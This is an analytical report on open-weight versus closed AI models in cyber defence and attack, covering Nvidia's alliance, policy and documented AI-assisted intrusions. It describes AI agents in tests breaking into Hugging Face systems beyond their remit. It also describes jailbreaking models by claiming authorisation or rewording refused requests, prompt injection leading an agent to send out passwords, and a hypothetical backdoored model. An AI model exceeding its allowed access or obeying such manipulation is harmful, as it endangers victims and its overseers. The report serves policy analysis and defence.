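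A proper test would give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same defensive tasks, such as finding attacks in logs, explaining malware, finding flaws and writing patches. If the filtered version did almost as well on all of these tasks and much worse at building exploits, filtering would be the best safeguard the alliance could propose. If its scores fell equally on everything, filtering would just produce a weaker model. *Deep Ignorance* cannot settle this, because few people need knowledge of biological weapons for defensive work, whereas an incident responder uses knowledge of attacks every day.

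Defenders could restore some of what they lose. A security company could train the model further on its own records of past intrusions, or give it a reference guide to attackers' commands along with the logs. Attackers could try the same methods, although security companies usually have larger collections of well-labelled examples. A company like CrowdStrike could probably do this, but a small hospital would have to wait for someone else to do it.

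### Testing before release

If developers cannot repair a safeguard after release, they have to find problems beforehand through the "rigorous evaluation" in Nvidia's proposal. Their practices vary widely. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more thorough process. Beam's developer rated the model's effect on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and on the risk of losing control of AI, as "Limited". For the biological rating, it compared Beam with 12 open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

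An evaluator also has to decide how to count refusals. If a model gets 100 dangerous questions, refuses 40 and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly, it scores 45% when refusals count as wrong answers and 75% when they are excluded. The 45% score describes fairly well what a user can get from a closed model with reliable guardrails, but 75% is the better guide for an open model, because a user can remove the refusals. Beam's developer reported refusals separately on one biology test but counted them as wrong on three others, so those three scores may understate the model's knowledge.

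Comparing a new model with existing open models is a reasonable way to estimate its marginal risk. But if each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, ten releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if no developer judged its own model risky. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing also applies here.

### When closed safeguards fail

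Nvidia replies to critics that closing a model does not eliminate the risk of misuse, and tests support this. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works for nearly any forbidden request. With it, the model produced forbidden content for every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had supplied, even when working as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

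The difference is in what the developer can do next. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's discovery. If a jailbreak works for T days before the developer blocks it, and attackers then need G days to find another, the guardrails are down for this share of the time:

T / (T + G)

With T = 20, attackers can get past the guardrails a third of the time if G = 40 and 80% of the time if G = 5. If someone runs an open model with its refusals removed, G is zero and they can do so 100% of the time.

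Closed models can come close to 100% too. Developers cannot block a jailbreak they haven't noticed, and when there are hundreds, an attacker can switch to another when one stops working. A fix may also fail. AISI could not confirm that OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, because a configuration problem prevented the test. A closed model's advantage therefore depends on how quickly its developer finds and blocks jailbreaks, which outsiders seldom have the records to measure.

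Even an imperfect guardrail slows an attacker down, and each attempt may leave evidence that leads the developer to close the attacker's account. But the same control also lets developers make defenders' work harder, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 a stricter classifier after the June bypass. That change would not have affected a defender running GLM-5.2.

The harm from an open model's missing guardrails also changes over time. The weights remain usable, but the model can find fewer flaws as software makers repair them. An old open model is most dangerous to organisations that never install the repairs.

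Open releases also limit what guardrails on closed models can achieve. If OpenAI blocks a jailbreak that let people write a certain kind of exploit, an attacker can switch to an open model that writes it without refusing. Guardrails on closed models then keep attackers only from skills that open models do not yet have. Open models are 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, so the guardrails restrict access to each new skill for about that long.

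## Observed attacks: which models do attackers use?

Many attackers already use capable AI, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other alliance members argue. In most of the well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, attackers used closed models, which they manipulated with deceptive prompts or accessed with stolen credentials. Far fewer reports describe attacks with open-weight models, but those attacks are also much harder for investigators to find.

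### Attacks with closed models

Anthropic has published the most detailed cases. In September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against roughly 30 organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports a handful of confirmed successful intrusions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, rewrite the malware until it no longer did. Security companies normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, and this routine removes much of that delay. The group stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

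In one break-in, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These cases support the alliance's premise that intruders can do damage quickly. Anthropic's two-day target for approving defenders is too slow to help a company that has not enrolled before a three-hour attack.

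A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. In one month the group collected more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment alone. But none of the operations in the report depended on a kind of attack new to defenders. The attackers mostly used the models to do work that had previously required a team.

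Anthropic has an interest in how people see its safeguards, so a case that came to light without its help is useful. Security researchers at OALABS obtained the working files of a hacker in Addis Ababa who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against at least 14 companies. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes him as not very skilled. His prompts were often vague, and Claude filled in the gaps. He told the models that the companies had authorised his work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got his answer by rewording the request.

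These models were close to the frontier but not the strongest in existence. The attackers in Anthropic's report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. This is only weak evidence that the stricter safeguards worked, because Fable was public for only about two months of the period and Anthropic may have missed some abuse.

Stronger evidence comes from a Russian-speaking extortionist who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. He tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. He would have had little reason to try if he already had equally good AI. Huang's statement that attackers have frontier AI is therefore too strong if "frontier" means the best models, but roughly right if it means the models of a few months earlier.

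### Stolen and disguised access

Closing an account does not stop an attacker who uses someone else's. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to an AI service. He mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners and broke into at least 14 of his 42 targets, which included political parties and media organisations. ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to their victims' keys when they found them. The victim then paid for the attacker's computing, and the activity appeared under the victim's name.

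This trade makes it hard to know which model an attacker used, because neither a seller's advertisement nor a buyer's belief is good evidence of it. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised to criminals as an independent model, ran on jailbroken commercial services.

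Attackers steal computing power too. In an intrusion that Google investigated, the attacker switched on AI services in a victim's cloud account, rented machines there and requested a larger quota of graphics processors, according to SecurityBrief. Such processors can run a large open-weight model. A criminal who has broken into a rich company may therefore be able to run GLM-5.2 even if a small hospital can't afford the server for it.

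### Attacks with open-weight models

An early case was PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russia-linked group APT28 used in 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it queried open models on Hugging Face for Windows commands and ran those commands to collect files and information about the victim's system. The commands were fairly simple, and a programmer could have written them into the malware beforehand. APT28 also relied on Hugging Face to host the models, so it did not use the main advantage that open weights offer an attacker, which is that they can be run without a host that could cut off access.

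Unit 42, the research team of the alliance member Palo Alto Networks, documented a more ambitious attempt by a hacker in Zhuhai, China. He connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, and gave it orders through the messaging service Telegram. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent:

- downloaded a public exploit for one program, found 84 installations on the internet and gave up when the only vulnerable one lacked the settings that the exploit needed
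- surveyed ten families of software and chose a more widely used program, with about 25,000 installations in China
- sampled roughly 100 of those, found three running vulnerable versions and failed to break into any of them, because their forms required a login

The hacker also attacked other targets by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems. The AI saved him a great deal of time in choosing targets but did not get him into any system. Unit 42 argues that the agent failed only narrowly, since weaker settings would have let it in. That is fair, although ordinary precautions stopped it everywhere it tried.

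In October a more capable group ran a successful campaign, which CrowdStrike, another alliance member, attributes to Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names the models as DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM". The group ran them in ARTEX, an open-source harness in which several agents share the work of a break-in. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, and notes that no government or victim had confirmed the findings.

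*ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations. That is less than 5% of the targets, but failures elsewhere matter little to a spy who gets into a foreign ministry. Vapor Panda had been active since 2021, and the AI probably let it pursue more routes into networks at once rather than take on a new kind of mission. A person still directed the agents. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone in one intrusion.

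This is the strongest public evidence that an open-weight model has helped with serious attacks. But DeepSeek sells access to its models as well as publishing their weights. CrowdStrike's phrase "another commercial LLM" suggests that Vapor Panda used the paid service, as the hacker in Zhuhai certainly did. If so, neither attacker needed the weights to be public, although DeepSeek's weaker guardrails may have mattered to both.

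ARTEX's author withdrew it on 8 October, nine days before Vapor Panda's campaign began, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition remained in use in late November. Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) reports that officials have since tied the tool to those breaches. Knowing that attackers used ARTEX does not reveal which model they used, because the harness can run on more than one. But the critics' point about recall evidently applies to harnesses as well as weights, and the alliance wants to share both.

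No investigator appears to have publicly attributed a campaign to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The Zhuhai hacker had set up older GLM and Kimi models but hardly used them. But within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some found that they only had to say they wanted to protect their company from the attack they were asking about. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint, who described the forum talk, added that much of the AI-written malware seen in real attacks was not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI at scale.

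### What investigators can see

The way investigators identified the model differs sharply between the two groups of cases:

| Kind of model | Attacker | How investigators identified the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | The developer detected the activity on its own service |
| Closed | Russian espionage group | The same |
| Closed | ShinyHunters affiliates | The same |
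| Closed | French-speaking hacktivist | The same |
| Closed | Hacker in Addis Ababa | Researchers obtained files from a machine he was using |
| Open-weight, on Hugging Face | APT28 | The malware contained the requests |
| Open-weight, on DeepSeek's service | Hacker in Zhuhai | His agent accidentally put his files on the internet |
| DeepSeek and an unnamed model | Vapor Panda | The group's control server exposed the agents' transcripts |

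Developers of closed models can search for abuse every day, but outsiders usually learn that an attacker used an open-weight model only when the attacker makes a mistake. If an attacker runs the model on a properly secured machine of his own, neither the developer nor any hosting company has a record of its use. The victim sees only the resulting commands, which look much the same whichever model wrote them.

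Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with private copies of open ones. Developers detect 30 of the closed-model attacks, and three of the open-model attacks come to light because the attackers were careless. The published record would then contain ten times as many closed-model attacks as open-model ones, although the two were equally common. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the scarcity of confirmed open-model attacks is not good evidence that they are rare.

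The developers' reports are also selective. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. For another study, it analysed 832 cases of malicious use. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* describes these as the subset of banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Attackers who were caught early or asked for little would be less likely to appear.

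*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that Cisco's Talos team collected from attackers' own computers, so it does not rely on developers. But the prompts came from programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so the analysis covers cloud-based AI and cannot show how many attackers run a model locally.

Many other reports do not name the model. In August, three US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to prepare attacks on Siemens industrial controllers, which water utilities and factories use (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*). Investigators can seldom tell from a finished script which model wrote it. CyberInsider summarises a Google investigation of an attacker who built and launched a campaign in under six hours and stole thousands of credentials, but identifies his AI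 only as a coding chatbot.

Google's reports do show how quickly attackers' methods are changing. In September, the company had not seen anyone use a fully automatic system to find and exploit unknown flaws in real targets. *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026) reports that by November, attackers were using AI to study software updates, work out which flaw each one repaired and build an attack without human involvement. These attacks use flaws that already have a patch, so they mostly threaten organisations that install updates slowly.

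### Two readings of the record

Uren concludes from the Addis Ababa case that strict guardrails on closed models achieve little. The hacker got what he wanted from two closed models, and Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their own systems and those of private companies.

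The opposing view is that guardrails and bans do hinder attackers, but open-weight models give them an alternative. The Zhuhai hacker is the best example. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks the controls on Western models probably led him to choose DeepSeek. *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* ("Hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse"; Antipov, 2026) attributes a similar claim to the security firm ReliaQuest.

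A boycott is hard to reconcile with the market in stolen Claude keys. The Zhuhai hacker may also have chosen DeepSeek for other reasons. He reached the Western models through a proxy but could connect to DeepSeek directly. DeepSeek is also far cheaper. At the prices the UK AI Security Institute reported in July, the same number of tokens that Vapor Panda's agents used for planning would cost about $17 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus. An attacker might pick DeepSeek for its price even if Claude never refused him.

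The two views are easier to compare with a simple formula. Let c be the share of attackers whom closed developers catch and shut out, s the share of those who switch to an open model, and r how effective they are with it compared with the closed one. If the attackers are otherwise alike, and those who do not switch lose the help of AI, policing closed models prevents this share of the harm that AI adds:

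c × (1 − s × r)

| Invented situation | c | s | r | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers catch many attackers, and open models are a poor substitute | 50% | 60% | 70% | 29% |
| Developers catch few attackers | 10% | 60% | 70% | 6% |
| Developers catch many attackers, but open models are a good substitute | 50% | 90% | 95% | 7% |

Restriction achieves little in both of the last two situations, but for different reasons. In the first of these, developers catch few attackers, so a better open model can undo little of their work. In the last, their work would have prevented 29% of the harm, but good open models have reduced that to 7%. Uren gives both reasons, arguing that closed guardrails failed and that open models have caught up. Only the failure of guardrails supports the alliance's case for further releases, and even then, a new open model might help people who had never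 managed to use a closed one.

### Evidence that would separate them

Investigators could test the displacement argument by tracking attackers after a developer bans them. If a group returns within days on stolen keys or new accounts, the ban failed and open models had little to do with the failure. If it returns with an open-weight model and breaks into as many organisations as before, the displacement argument is right. If it breaks into far fewer, the ban worked. The developer cannot see what attackers do after they leave its service, so it would have to compare dates with the companies that investigate the next break-ins.

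Black-market prices offer a second test. Criminals went to great lengths to get access to Claude in the first half of 2026, which suggests that many of them did not yet find open models a good substitute. If GLM-5.3 changed that, the price of stolen access should have fallen relative to that of other stolen accounts after the model's release in August. A steady relative price would suggest that closed models still give attackers something they cannot get from open ones.

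To correct the bias in the record, firms such as CrowdStrike and Google's Mandiant could publish counts from all the intrusions they investigate, including those in which they could not identify the model. They would have to check any attacker's machine they recover for local model software as well as logs from commercial services. Companies that host open-weight models could report how many accounts they close for hacking. Those reports would miss attackers who run private copies, but they would cover attackers like the one in Zhuhai, whose agent sent requests to DeepSeek's own service.

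## What the alliance has delivered and what it asks of governments

Nvidia launched the alliance to give defenders everywhere "open, frontier tools they can trust and control". Members have contributed mostly software for supervising AI agents, and none of the contributions announced in July and August is a frontier model. The strongest open models, including the one Hugging Face used, come from Chinese companies outside the alliance, and the US government has considered banning some of them.

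### The contributions

The fullest list is the one Nvidia published on 4 August. With the items named at the launch, the main contributions are:

| Kind | Contributions |
|---|---|
| Models | Nvidia's Nemotron family, with training data and methods; two of Cisco's small Antares models; Mistral's Shieldstral classifier |
| Harnesses for building agents | Nvidia's NOOA, Amazon's Strands Agents, SpaceXAI's Grok Build |
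| Harnesses for finding software flaws | Microsoft's MDASH, Capital One's VulnHunter, and others from Cloudflare and Visa |
| Tools that restrict or record what agents do | Nvidia's OpenShell, Amazon's Cedar, Palo Alto Networks' Agent Guard and Agent Watch, Perplexity's Numbat, Uber's ADR |
| Tools that test models and agents | Nvidia's Garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and RAMPART |
| Repair and recovery | IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell (digitally signed patches), Veeam's Kanister (data recovery) |

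Several of these projects, including Cedar and Kanister, are older than the alliance, so the list is a better guide to what members are willing to share than to what the alliance has led them to build. Akamai contributes findings from its research on attacks rather than a model or a program.

An incident responder could use Uber's ADR to reconstruct what an AI agent did, including the prompt, the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and the result. Suppose an employee's coding agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and sends a password file to a stranger. An ordinary log may show only that the agent opened the file and sent it. With ADR's record, the responder can trace the theft to the page, block the page and look for other agents that read it. Uber runs the system on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. But ADR follows agents on a company's own machines. The agents that broke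 into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so such a record would have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face.

LangChain's contribution comes closer to solving Sundaram's problem. The company is adding functions to its open-source harnesses that let an agent save its progress and switch to another model when the first one fails. A responder could start a log analysis on a closed model and, if that model refuses, have the agent continue on a local copy of GLM-5.2. She would have to configure the agent to treat a refusal as a failure, because some closed models return refusals with the status code for a successful request. Switching also doesn't keep the evidence confidential, because the closed model has already received part of it.

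None of the listed models could replace GLM-5.2 for the whole job. Antares and Shieldstral do narrow tasks, and Nemotron does not lead even the American open-weight models. Amazon Ergo led that group in Raschka's December comparison, but Nvidia does not list it among Amazon's contributions. SpaceXAI said in July that it planned to publish the weights of its Grok models, but they are not on Nvidia's August list.

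An organisation could adopt almost all of the non-model contributions in the table without running an open-weight model. The contributions therefore fit the members' claim that security depends on the whole system around a model, but they do much less to support the claim that defenders need open frontier models.

### A scheme for reporting AI accidents

The alliance's main joint project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed system for reporting accidents with AI agents. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which opened the draft for comment on 4 August, models SAFE on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation.

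According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report any case in which an AI system enters someone else's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. An operator who believed that the agent was in a simulation would still have to report. Members would keep the agent's prompts, actions and permissions as evidence, and follow this timetable:

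- as soon as possible, warn the organisations affected (Cybersecurity Dive gives a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data)
- within four business days, send SAFE a confidential first report
- within 30 days, publish a preliminary account where appropriate
- within 90 days, report on repairs

The Hugging Face intrusion gives an idea of what these rules would change. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on Monday 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. If the clock starts when a company learns of an incident, OpenAI would have had until Friday to file its first report, so its disclosure came before the deadline. The deadlines would not have made OpenAI notice the intrusion any sooner.

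The duty to report near misses might have mattered more. In late June a monitoring tool had flagged odd behaviour in a similar test, and OpenAI's staff let the run continue. If they had been required to report it, outside experts might have asked whether the test was properly sealed off. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise it as a near miss.

Companies also have reasons not to report. SAFE offers no safe harbour, a promise that regulators or courts will not use a voluntary report against the company that made it. American aviation regulators, by contrast, waive penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report to NASA. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies. That is encouraging, but a company risks much less by agreeing with a draft than by handing over the records of an embarrassing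 accident.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose test accidents prompted much of the concern, are outside the alliance, so Cybersecurity Dive doubts that the guidelines will be widely adopted. SAFE may also add to existing confusion over how to report AI flaws. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes reporting channels that collect different information and do not share it with one another.

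SAFE was still a request for comments in early September, and no finished version appears to have come out by early December. The reported draft also leaves out the event central to the alliance's argument, a closed model's refusal to help during an intrusion. If members submitted their blocked requests along with their accidents, SAFE could show how often such refusals happen and how much time defenders lose to them.

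### Who controls the alliance

The launch announcement mentioned no charter, board or schedule, and Nvidia was plainly in charge. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, calls it "a little troubling" for one company to direct such a group. He quotes Alan Shimel, founder of the technology publisher Techstrong, who argued at the time of the launch that the project needed "one neutral home".

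The move to the Linux Foundation in September largely answered that complaint, because competitors can now contribute without handing their work to a project that Nvidia runs. The move did less to clarify what the alliance will produce and when. In early September the alliance's website described its aims and invited comments on SAFE, but named no board members and gave no delivery dates.

### Relying on Chinese models

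The strongest open models are Chinese partly because of how the leading American laboratories make money. If OpenAI or Anthropic published its best weights, it would give away its main product. A Chinese laboratory with fewer paying customers abroad presumably has less to lose and can win users by giving its model away.

Dario Amodei emphasises another cause, distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In a statement that Anthropic published in late July, he argues that Chinese laboratories use it to make up for a shortage of advanced chips, and that it brings them to within a few months of American models. The July open-weights letter defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique, but accepts that unlawful copying needs targeted remedies.

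If Amodei is right, the open models that defenders run get some of their capability from the closed models they are meant to replace. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new technical barriers to distillation in October. If these barriers work, future open models may take longer to catch up with closed ones. That would weaken both the attackers and the defenders who depend on open models.

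One risk is that a developer could train a model to behave normally in most circumstances but fail in particular ones, for example by overlooking one espionage group's tools in a log. Running the model offline would stop it from sending data to China but would not correct this fault, and testers might never try the input that reveals it. Nobody appears to have shown that GLM-5.2 has such a flaw, but a government agency investigating Chinese hackers has good reason not to depend on a single Chinese model.

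The law could also change. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that Washington was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Z.ai has been on that list since January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu, and has kept publishing weights. Zhou found that by October Washington had listed no company over the distillation allegations and was relying on other measures, such as bans on government purchases. Uren also reported that Beijing was considering limits on exporting Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Neither government can erase a copy a hospital has downloaded, but either could make the next version hard to get.

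Western alternatives exist, but they are somewhat less capable. Amazon Ergo is the strongest American one, and Nvidia's Nemotron is the most open. In Europe, Mistral publishes weights, though its contribution to the alliance is a safety classifier rather than a model for investigating intrusions. Companies can also retrain a Chinese model. Harvey, an American company that makes AI for lawyers, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3, according to Webull. Nvidia cites an evaluation published by Cognition, an alliance member, as evidence that further training can reduce the security risks of models derived from open ones. Retraining may correct faults that the new owner can test for, but it offers less assurance about hidden ones.

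### What members ask of governments

In its launch post, Nvidia asked policymakers to treat open models, harnesses and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". It asked governments to avoid blanket restrictions on open frontier systems and to join companies in paying for shared datasets, evaluation methods, attack simulators and testing tools. The funding request is easier to support, because attack simulators and good tests would help defenders whether they use open or closed models, and would help regulators judge which models are dangerous.

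The letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, makes a broader economic case. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft organised it and interprets it as an attempt to prevent limits on open-weight models. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories on the first day, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August. The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared training resources and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

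The main public appeal for open weights is a letter signed by Nvidia and other allies of Akamai. Its August version lists Akamai's competitor Cloudflare as a signatory, but not Akamai or Anthropic. Akamai and other alliance members did sign a different letter in August, on cyber defence, which OpenAI hosted. Its signatories, who included closed-model companies such as Anthropic, warned that AI-enabled attacks were about to grow in scale.

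Members have sometimes relied too heavily on the Hugging Face case to support this policy. Red Hat gave it as a reason for signing the July letter and called open-weight models "critical to resolving the threat". But Hugging Face's staff cut off the agents before GLM-5.2 did its main work. The case is stronger evidence for letting companies use open models than for releasing ever more powerful ones.

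David Sacks opposes restrictions on open models because of competition with China. In August he said that such limits "would do nothing to stop Chinese labs from shipping the next Kimi" and would cripple American start-ups such as Harvey. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) agrees that American regulators cannot directly control what a Chinese laboratory publishes.

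This is a good argument against restricting an American open model that is no stronger than its Chinese rivals, because attackers would use the Chinese one instead. It works less well for a model that is stronger than those rivals. If an American laboratory published weights as capable as today's best closed models, attackers everywhere would gain skills that no Chinese release had yet given them, and a rule against publication would delay this by several months.

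### The case for testing, delay and early access for defenders

Amodei opposes banning open-weight models as a category, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thinks that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, because the people who misuse them are rarely legitimate American businesses. The alliance agrees. Under such a ban, a hospital would have to stop using GLM-5.2, while the people attacking it could continue.

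He proposes mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. In June, Anthropic had gone further and proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. The public would learn of a danger from testing alone, but the power to block a release could prevent a company from publishing the weights, which cannot be undone.

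Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. He thinks it "at least as likely" that attackers would gain more. His main example comes from biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years. The example applies only partly to hacking, because software makers can often write a patch in weeks. But releasing a general-purpose model's weights releases its capabilities in both fields. So a government could find that a model was good for network defence and still have reason to stop its release because of what it could do in biology.

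A testing law would need a threshold, and the choice of threshold would affect which models could be released. Kimi K3 never completed a browser exploit in the July government tests, while GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. A rule that blocked open models with that ability would have allowed Kimi K3 and stopped GLM-5.3. A rule based on marginal risk might have allowed GLM-5.3 too, if it added little risk beyond that of the open models already available.

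The strongest objection to testing is that it has to be global to work. Amodei admits this and hopes that China will cooperate out of self-interest, at least on biological weapons. If it does not, Western developers will face delays while Chinese ones publish as before. Moonshot's conduct is somewhat encouraging. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, though neither controlled the release. Moonshot also says it aims not to push hacking ability beyond what existing models can do, which amounts to a voluntary form of delayed release.

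Delaying a model's wider release does the most good when defenders use the time, which is the reason for giving them the model first. The US government is increasingly involved in deciding which defenders get early access. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people who said the administration had begun to choose which companies and organisations get the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private releases. The same week, the White House launched a clearinghouse with companies to deal with software vulnerabilities.

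A government can include a water utility that no AI company would choose as a customer, and it can coordinate repairs among competitors. It can also exclude foreign defenders for political reasons. Under such a system, a company abroad might need permission from both Washington and the developer, which would strengthen Sundaram's complaint.

### The rules at the end of 2026

American policy is currently less strict with open models than with closed ones. An executive order of June 2026 allows the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for these reviews. The framework would exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

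Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models") reports that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Developers submit these models voluntarily, although some in the industry think it risky to skip the review. Open-weight models could come under review later if their abilities increase sharply.

The framework exempts open models, which nobody can recall once they are released, and covers closed models, which their developers can still correct or withdraw. The irreversibility of open releases would suggest the opposite approach. The exemption does little harm while American open models are months behind closed ones. It would do more harm if a company released the weights of a frontier model, unless officials noticed the jump in capability before the release.

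Outsiders cannot check the framework's details. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on 13 October that the administration had still not published it, and described it as a de facto licensing system. The government also has not fully adopted the alliance's language of "defensive assets". *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found that a White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security leaves out open-weight AI.

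The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free licence from preparing the technical documentation it requires of others. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. The Act also covers foreign developers who put a model on the European market.

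Britain relies more on testing. AISI publishes its evaluations but does not license releases, so it could use its findings on Kimi K3 to warn British companies about what attackers would soon have, but could not delay attackers' access to it.

### Who stands to gain

Nvidia can afford to give models away because a hospital that downloads Nemotron still needs hardware. The same logic applies to many of its allies. Dell sells servers, Fireworks AI rents out open models, and Palo Alto Networks gives away small tools developed from a paid identity-security platform. Security companies also profit from the spread of AI agents, because each agent is another thing to protect. The July letter was also signed by investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, whose start-ups can save money by building on free models.

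OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, and both are preparing to go public. Axios expects that a victory for open models would make AI more of a commodity and reduce both companies' profit margins. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI strategy lead pushes for regulatory pressure on Chinese open-weight models* (2026) relays an Axios report that American frontier laboratories had asked the administration to consider banning Kimi K3 and other advanced Chinese models, but it does not name the laboratories. It also says that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called on the government to create regulatory uncertainty around such models and withdrew the idea after criticism. OpenAI signed the letter in favour of open weights within days.

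Amodei says he has never aimed to protect Anthropic from competition. His rejection of a ban is evidence for this, since a ban would have helped his company. But he also supports stricter chip controls and action against distillation, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales. Anthropic and Nvidia are each asking the government for rules that would keep their main product in demand.
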